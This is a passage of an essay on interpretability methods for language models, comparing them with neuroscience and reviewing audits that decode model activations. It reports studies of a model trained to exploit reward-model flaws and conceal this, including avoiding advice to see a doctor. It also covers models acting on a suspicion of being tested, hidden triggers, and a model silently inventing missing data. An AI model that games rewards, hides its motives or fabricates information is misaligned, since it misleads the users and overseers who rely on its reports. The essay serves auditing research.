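Researchers could answer the objection by adding the same vector where the supposed state is absent. In the reward experiment, they could remove the line of code, have the user ask for any whole number, and add the "penalized" vector. If Claude then starts avoiding even numbers, the vector works like an instruction. If the vector has an effect only when the line of code is present, it more probably altered information Claude already had.

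Another objection is that steering with a state can change a model's behaviour without showing that the state caused the original behaviour. Removing a state that was present in the original run is more informative than adding one, because if the behaviour changes, the original run probably depended on that state. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "Texas" features that were already active when Haiku answered "Austin", and Gurnee and colleagues removed words such as "fake" from Claude's activations in the blackmail test.

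Removal and steering can both produce activations that the model would never produce by itself. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to measure this. They had four open models judge whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that was otherwise identical. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. They put such values on a scale where the original value is +1, the value from the opposite statement is −1, and the midpoint is 0:

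dose = (value − 4) / 2

Researchers often "remove" a neuron by setting it to zero. On this scale, that is a dose of −2, well past the neuron's value on a false statement, so the neuron signals falsehood more strongly than it would on any false statement in this example. Setting the neuron to 4 would be closer to actually removing it.

In their experiments, effects were roughly proportional to the strength of the intervention between −1 and +1 but levelled off beyond that range. A strong intervention can therefore give a misleading picture of how the model normally works. Lindsey and colleagues needed six times the natural strength to switch Haiku from giving antonyms to giving synonyms. Steering with NLA edits is also strong. With α at 0.5, a vector at right angles to the activation turns it by about 27 degrees, far more than the 1.6 degrees that Denamganaï measured for a one-token edit.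 Vitenko used a strength of only 0.25 in the test above because even the control edits suppressed doubt at higher strengths. Researchers should therefore report results at several strengths and give most weight to those within the range the model produces on real prompts.

### Silenced birds and self-repairing models

Neuroscientists have found that even a large and reliable effect can mislead them about what a brain area does. Male zebra finches learn a courtship song and repeat it almost identically for life. The brain area Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which controls the song's timing. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, injected a drug that temporarily silenced Nif in five birds. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into something like the babbling of young birds. This result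 misleadingly suggests that Nif stores or produces part of the song.

The researchers then destroyed Nif permanently in five birds. When the birds first sang again, two days later, their songs were much the same as before. In another experiment, they recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side of the brain. HVC's activity dropped sharply and the song deteriorated, but both recovered within days. The birds did not need to relearn the song. HVC could produce it without Nif, but not immediately after losing its usual input.

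The same thing happened with rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex ruined their timing. The researchers then destroyed that area in one of these rats, and ten days later the rat performed as well as it had before.

Otchy and colleagues call an area "permissive" if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies information the behaviour depends on. Their results suggest that Nif is permissive for a song the bird already knows. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised that temporary and permanent changes had different effects. He said that any manipulation may show only one piece of the picture (Reardon, 2015, *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*).

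Interventions on a language model resemble the drug more than the permanent damage, because the model's weights stay fixed and its later layers can't adjust to an altered activation. If removing a state makes the model's answers worse, the state may have been instructive, or the later layers may just have received input they couldn't handle. This is another reason to look for specific changes, such as the model answering "Sacramento". The equivalent in the finches would have been singing another bird's song, but silencing Nif only made them sing badly.

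Disabling part of a language model can make that part look less important than it was, which is the opposite of what happened when Nif was silenced. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was disabled, a later one often compensated. (Attention layers move information between tokens.) *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same after disabling single attention heads, the components of those layers. This self-repair occurred across ordinary text, but it was imperfect and noisy.

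Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this is not repair. Suppose one neuron pushes a model towards answering "true" by 5 units, and another always pushes back by 40% of the first one's contribution. The net push is 5 − 2 = 3. Deleting the first neuron removes its 5 units but also the second neuron's 2 units of opposition, so the total falls by only 3. The second neuron is following the same rule as before, but a researcher who expected a fall of 5 would think that something had made up the other 2.

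They found this pattern in all four models. Of 81 later components selected because they wrote words for truth or falsehood, 52 opposed the main signal in proportion to its strength and 16 reinforced it. The evidence comes mostly from true-or-false questions, so it may not explain every case of self-repair. Either way, if an auditor removes a supposed suspicion of being tested and the model's behaviour doesn't change, this doesn't prove that the suspicion played no part.

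### Telling two descriptions of one state apart

Hu and colleagues cite the finches and self-repair to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A state is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the state changes the behaviour. Its causal role is what it does in producing that behaviour. Nif was causally relevant to the song, but its role was not to supply the song's content. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first say what operation they think a component performs, then predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, what will change, and what will stay roughly the same.

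The last kind of prediction is easy to overlook. In the Dallas case, suppressing "Dallas" left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged. If it had weakened those too, the researchers might have shown only that they had damaged the model.

Šekrst and Geld propose a routine check that uses the NLA's own tools. An auditor edits the clause about what a state does and measures whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the auditor marks the clause as unverified. Otherwise, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether the model's behaviour fits the clause. The check is easy to run, but it establishes the state's role only if the auditor chooses behaviours for which rival descriptions lead to different predictions.

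An NLA explanation might describe a state as Claude's belief that it is being tested, while a rival description is that the state only registers benchmark formatting, such as lettered answer options. Researchers could edit only the explanation's clause about being tested, not those about formatting, and use the difference between the two versions to weaken the state. For the two descriptions to make different predictions, researchers would need to measure a behaviour that Claude is already known to change when told it is in a test, such as how carefully it checks its work.

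| What researchers measure after weakening the state | If Claude believes it is being tested | If the state registers formatting |
|---|---|---|
| How often Claude says that someone will score its answer | Falls | Stays about the same |
| How carefully it checks its work | Changes towards its normal habits | Stays about the same |
| Whether it answers with a single letter | Stays about the same | Changes, often to a full sentence |
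| Its care on a chatty prompt that openly says it is a test | Changes | Stays about the same |
| Its answer style on a lettered quiz from a student checking homework | Stays about the same | Changes |

The last two rows matter most because they separate two things that usually occur together. To take an invented example, if researchers think the pattern in the middle column has a 60% chance of appearing when the state is a belief and a 5% chance when it is formatting, finding the pattern gives a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises the probability of a belief from 50% to 92%. For the realism edits, the ratio between the same two descriptions was close to 1.

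The two descriptions could also each be true of a different state. Claude may notice the lettered options and infer from them that it is being tested, just as Haiku infers Texas from Dallas. In that case, weakening the formatting state should also weaken the belief, but weakening the belief should not affect the formatting state. Researchers could check this by measuring both states after each change, at layers late enough to show the effect. If every attempt to change one state changes the other by the same amount, they have no evidence that there are two states, and the auditor should report only that Claude responded to something test-like in the prompt.

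## What can be tested in AI models but not in brains

Neuroscientists could not run the tests in that table on a person, because the tests involve weakening one state by a chosen amount, leaving the rest of the system alone, and running the same episode again. They developed their criticisms of decoding without these options, so some may not apply to a system that researchers can copy, rerun and retrain.

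### What a model allows

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay on why artificial networks are easier to study than brains, begins with the point that researchers can record every artificial neuron's response to as many stimuli as they want. For example, they can run a language model on a million texts and keep every activation. Horikawa's volunteers watched about 2,180 videos in a scanner, and each reading combined the activity of a huge number of neurons.

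Those activations also contain no measurement noise. Suppose a thought shifts a voxel's reading by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. An experimenter would need about 400 repetitions before the average shift was two standard errors above zero, and people don't watch a clip the same way after seeing it hundreds of times. In a model, one run gives the exact value and doesn't affect the next run. In practice, tiny rounding differences can arise between runs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these could affect whether Claude gave an even or an odd number in the reward experiment.

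Developers can also search a model's training data, if they kept it and know what to look for. Researchers can train a secret, a false fact or a motive into a copy of a model, which gives them a known answer to check a decoder against. The taboo words and the invented people served this purpose.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a mathematical account of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a network, argues that claims about deep learning models can face the most rigorous attempts to falsify them, unlike claims about weather, brains or economies. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) points out that a neuroscientist can attribute a puzzling result to a brain region that nobody recorded, but someone who can record and change everything in a network cannot attribute it to missing data, and may still be unable to explain how the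 network works.

### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience analyses to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely. They used a simulation to record the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment while the chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

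"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested a simulated chip by removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two games. The transistors only carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, so calling one that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor" reveals little about what it does.

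Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they knew that the ones they plotted had no direct role in setting that brightness. When they reduced the activity of the whole chip to six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The chip does use both, so the decoding was successful, but it gave them little insight into how the chip processes information.

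More data would not have helped, since they already had all of it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that AI researchers are making the same mistake with probes and activation patching, because they map correlations in a system without a theory of which parts do what. This criticism is fair for probes but less fair for activation patching, which intervenes on the model by copying an activation from one run into another.

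The main reply to Jonas and Kording is that they didn't use the methods now applied to language models. *Mechanistic?* (2024) emphasises that researchers can make causal interventions on neural networks that they can't make on the human brain. But Jonas and Kording could intervene on their chip just as freely, so access alone doesn't answer their critique. What an intervention tests matters more. Deleting a transistor to see whether a game starts is like disabling part of Claude to see whether it still writes English. Swapping "Texas" for "California" inside the model tests a specific idea about what an internal state means. An equivalent test on the chip would be to change a stored 5 to 9 while the chip is adding 5 and 3, and see whether the result is 12. Jonas and Kording say that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone had a way of guessing it.

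Verbalizers are good at producing guesses about what a system's state represents, but not about how the system computes. Suppose someone trained a verbalizer on the chip's transistor states, using descriptions of the screen as its warm start. It might write "a gorilla is about to throw a barrel" and be right every time, but an engineer would still learn nothing about how the chip adds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in NLAs, which describe what an activation encodes at one point but can't currently show what algorithm the model is carrying out.

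### An audit with an answer key

Vilas and colleagues recommend testing interpretability methods on systems whose design the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring system.

Other researchers had trained the motive into the model in two stages. They first trained it on the documents about the fictitious Oxford study, which attributed the 52 flaws to all reward models (the models that score answers during training). They then trained it to act on 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. One of the 52, an aversion to recommending that people see a doctor, was more harmful than the preference for chocolate.

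The auditor was another AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose because it had no knowledge of the earlier work on the target model. It could question the target, and in different runs it also had some combination of an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and a tool for searching the training data. Its task was to identify the root cause of the target's misbehaviour and list as many of the odd behaviours as it could.

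Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To win, a report had to establish that the model knew about its biases as a documented phenomenon, for instance by naming the Oxford study. Discovering that the model puts chocolate in recipes was not enough. The researchers had found that an earlier rubric gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. They then adjusted the rubric until Claude's grades matched the ones two of the researchers had given to 22 reports. The new clause was reasonable, but it favours the tools they were testing. Because they tuned the rubric on those 22 reports, agreement on them is weak evidence that Claude graded the rest correctly.

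| Training data the agent could search | What adding an NLA did |
|---|---|
| None | Let agents find the root cause in some runs, which earlier tools had not reliably done |
| Everything | Raised the win rate |
| Only the first-stage text, including the invented documents | No benefit |

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, decoded the response and found text that attributed the behaviour to "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. It didn't reliably help in any set-up.

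Agents that could search only the first-stage text did better than agents that could search everything. Those with access to everything assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly looked there, while those with only the first-stage text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The researchers describe the NLA as "almost a distraction" in this case. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen to the motive behind it. Auditors can rarely check such a claim, so it is encouraging that the NLA's text was right here.

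Without training data, NLA-equipped agents still won only about 12 to 15% of their runs, though this was four to five times the baseline rate. At 13%, ten independent runs would have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report. An auditor without an answer key would have ten reports, about nine of them wrong, and no easy way to tell which to believe.

### Why a planted motive may be easier to read

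The researchers knew which layer to decode because earlier work on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the model's midpoint. At the later layer they usually decode, the text mentioned individual biases but not the motive. An auditor looking for an unknown motive would have no earlier work to consult, and could easily conclude that the individual biases were all there was to find. A verbalizer that reads many layers, like the one Bazzani and Mossing built, might reduce this risk.

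The NLA also had the altered model's knowledge of the Oxford study in its own weights. This doesn't make the test unrealistic, because Anthropic would start an NLA the same way in a real audit. To find out how much the activations contributed, researchers could run the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 answering the same prompts. If the text still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea would almost certainly have come from the NLA's weights.

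The planted motive was also easier to verbalize because the target had learned from documents that described reward-model bias in plain English, which gave the verbalizer an existing phrase to use. A motive that a model picks up because it happened to earn rewards may never have been described in any document. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations can't be put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for some behaviour may be unable to describe that trigger even though other methods can detect it.

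### Faulty data that turned up later

Lindsay warns against testing methods only on questions with known answers, because researchers may be guided to the answer partly by what they already know and then credit the method. A method is more impressive if it reveals a mechanism nobody had thought of and later experiments confirm it.

The case of Claude Opus 4.6 answering English prompts in other languages comes closer to this standard. The NLA's text suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They then counted references to languages in the NLA's text for five transcripts where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The text referred to the language of the coming answer well before the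 model used it, and almost never to other foreign languages.

The researchers suspected, and later found, faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not. This would explain the pattern, because a model trained on such pairs would learn to answer in the user's supposed native language, which it would have to infer from small clues.

The discovery is strong confirmation because it didn't depend on the verbalizer. A language prior could explain a plausible sentence about Russian speakers, but not the presence of mismatched examples in a training set. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the researchers gave their explanation a 20% chance of being right before they searched. They had a 90% chance of finding such data if it was right and a 3% chance if it was wrong. Finding the data then has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the explanation's probability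 to 88%.

The ratio depends heavily on the 3% figure. A thorough search of a very large data set will find many kinds of mistake, and if mismatched pairs were common enough that the researchers had a 30% chance of finding some anyway, the ratio would be only 3. Developers could determine whether the pairs cause the language switching by removing them, retraining the model and checking whether it still switches. Researchers cannot run an equivalent experiment on a person's upbringing.

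The faulty data are good evidence of what caused the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the NLA read the model's guess about the user from its activations. Anthropic typically starts its NLAs from early versions of the model under study, so this verbalizer may have learned the same tendency from the same faulty data and produced "Russian" without reading it from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues' test also showed that language models could suggest the right explanation from a description of the behaviour alone.

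Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to investigate why Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that an answer was 24 and then kept writing 48. They already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers. By Lindsay's reasoning, NLA text that fits an existing suspicion is less impressive than text that leads to a new one.

### Checking the working behind an answer

Researchers can also check decoded text on mathematics problems, because they know what correct working looks like and a wrong answer can be a clue to the mistake behind it. In one study that Bazzani and Mossing cite, researchers gave about 900 competition problems to three open models, which had to answer immediately without writing any working. They used the models' released NLAs to decode the activation just before the answer, then graded whether the text revealed the method, the intermediate values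 and any mistake.

One of the best results came from asking Gemma-3-27B for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The decoded text included the formula for a slope, the value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Most of the decoded text contained at best hints of reasoning, mixed with irrelevant methods and numbers. Even a clear result may not show how the model reached its answer. When Gemma was asked how many diagonals an octagon has, the text gave the general formula, n(n − 3)/2, and the correct answer, 20. Gemma may have used the formula to calculate the answer, or it may have remembered both.

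Wrong answers are more informative than correct ones. A verbalizer that recovers the problem from the activation could solve it and describe correct working, but this wouldn't explain why the model got it wrong. The verbalizer's text gave a reasonably clear account of the mistake for two of Gemma's 763 wrong answers. In one, Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The text mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of these.

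Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without the NLA's text, so the text may not be the direct view of Gemma's confusion that it looks like. The researchers also edited the text to describe the right problem and steered Gemma with the difference between the two versions, which changed its answer to 6. Across 65 of the more promising problems, this kind of steering corrected 11 answers, while steering with the vector from a randomly chosen different problem corrected 10. Most of the successes therefore probably came from disturbing the activation rather than fixing a particular mistake.

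An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B showed even more clearly that a decoder can produce the steps of a solution itself. When the oracle could read Qwen's activations on the words of the problem, it wrote out a solution even when Qwen had got the problem completely wrong.

These results don't prove that the NLAs missed any reasoning. Gemma solved only about 15% of the problems, and it may have guessed at many of the others without doing any reasoning that an NLA could report. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on 4,913 problems with Qwen3-8B, but theirs was easier to pass. An NLA succeeded if any of five descriptions named a technique that could plausibly have led to Qwen's answer, even if Qwen hadn't used it.

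### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can also study misbehavior that a model shows without special training, in situations where they know the facts. Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 clerical tasks for Qwen3-8B, such as finding a citation or checking the status of a record, and made them impossible by leaving out necessary information. They kept the cases where Qwen reliably invented the missing information without disclosing this. They then decoded activations from the invented passage into text, and a judge assessed whether the text indicated that the information was made up. Some of the decoded text did, with phrases such as "mock license records". The judge flagged only about 1% of transcripts in which Qwen had invented nothing.

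Nobody trained Qwen to do this, so the test is less artificial than one with a planted motive. But the answer key records only that the information was invented, not that Qwen knew this. A verbalizer might have inferred from traces of the failed search that the information had no source. The scores also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use the test to compare different kinds of NLA.

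An auditor looking for a real hidden aim has no known answer to check against, so they have to rely on how the method performed in tests where the answer was known. Vilas and colleagues suggest asking how likely a method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. The Haiku audit didn't test this, because its target did have a hidden motive. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden aim, and an auditing agent correctly identifies it in 13% of runs. If the agent also reports a convincing but false aim in 5% of runs on models without one, only about 12% of its reports of hidden aims will be right. Researchers could measure the false-report rate by having the same agent audit an ordinary Haiku 3.5 with the same tools and instructions.
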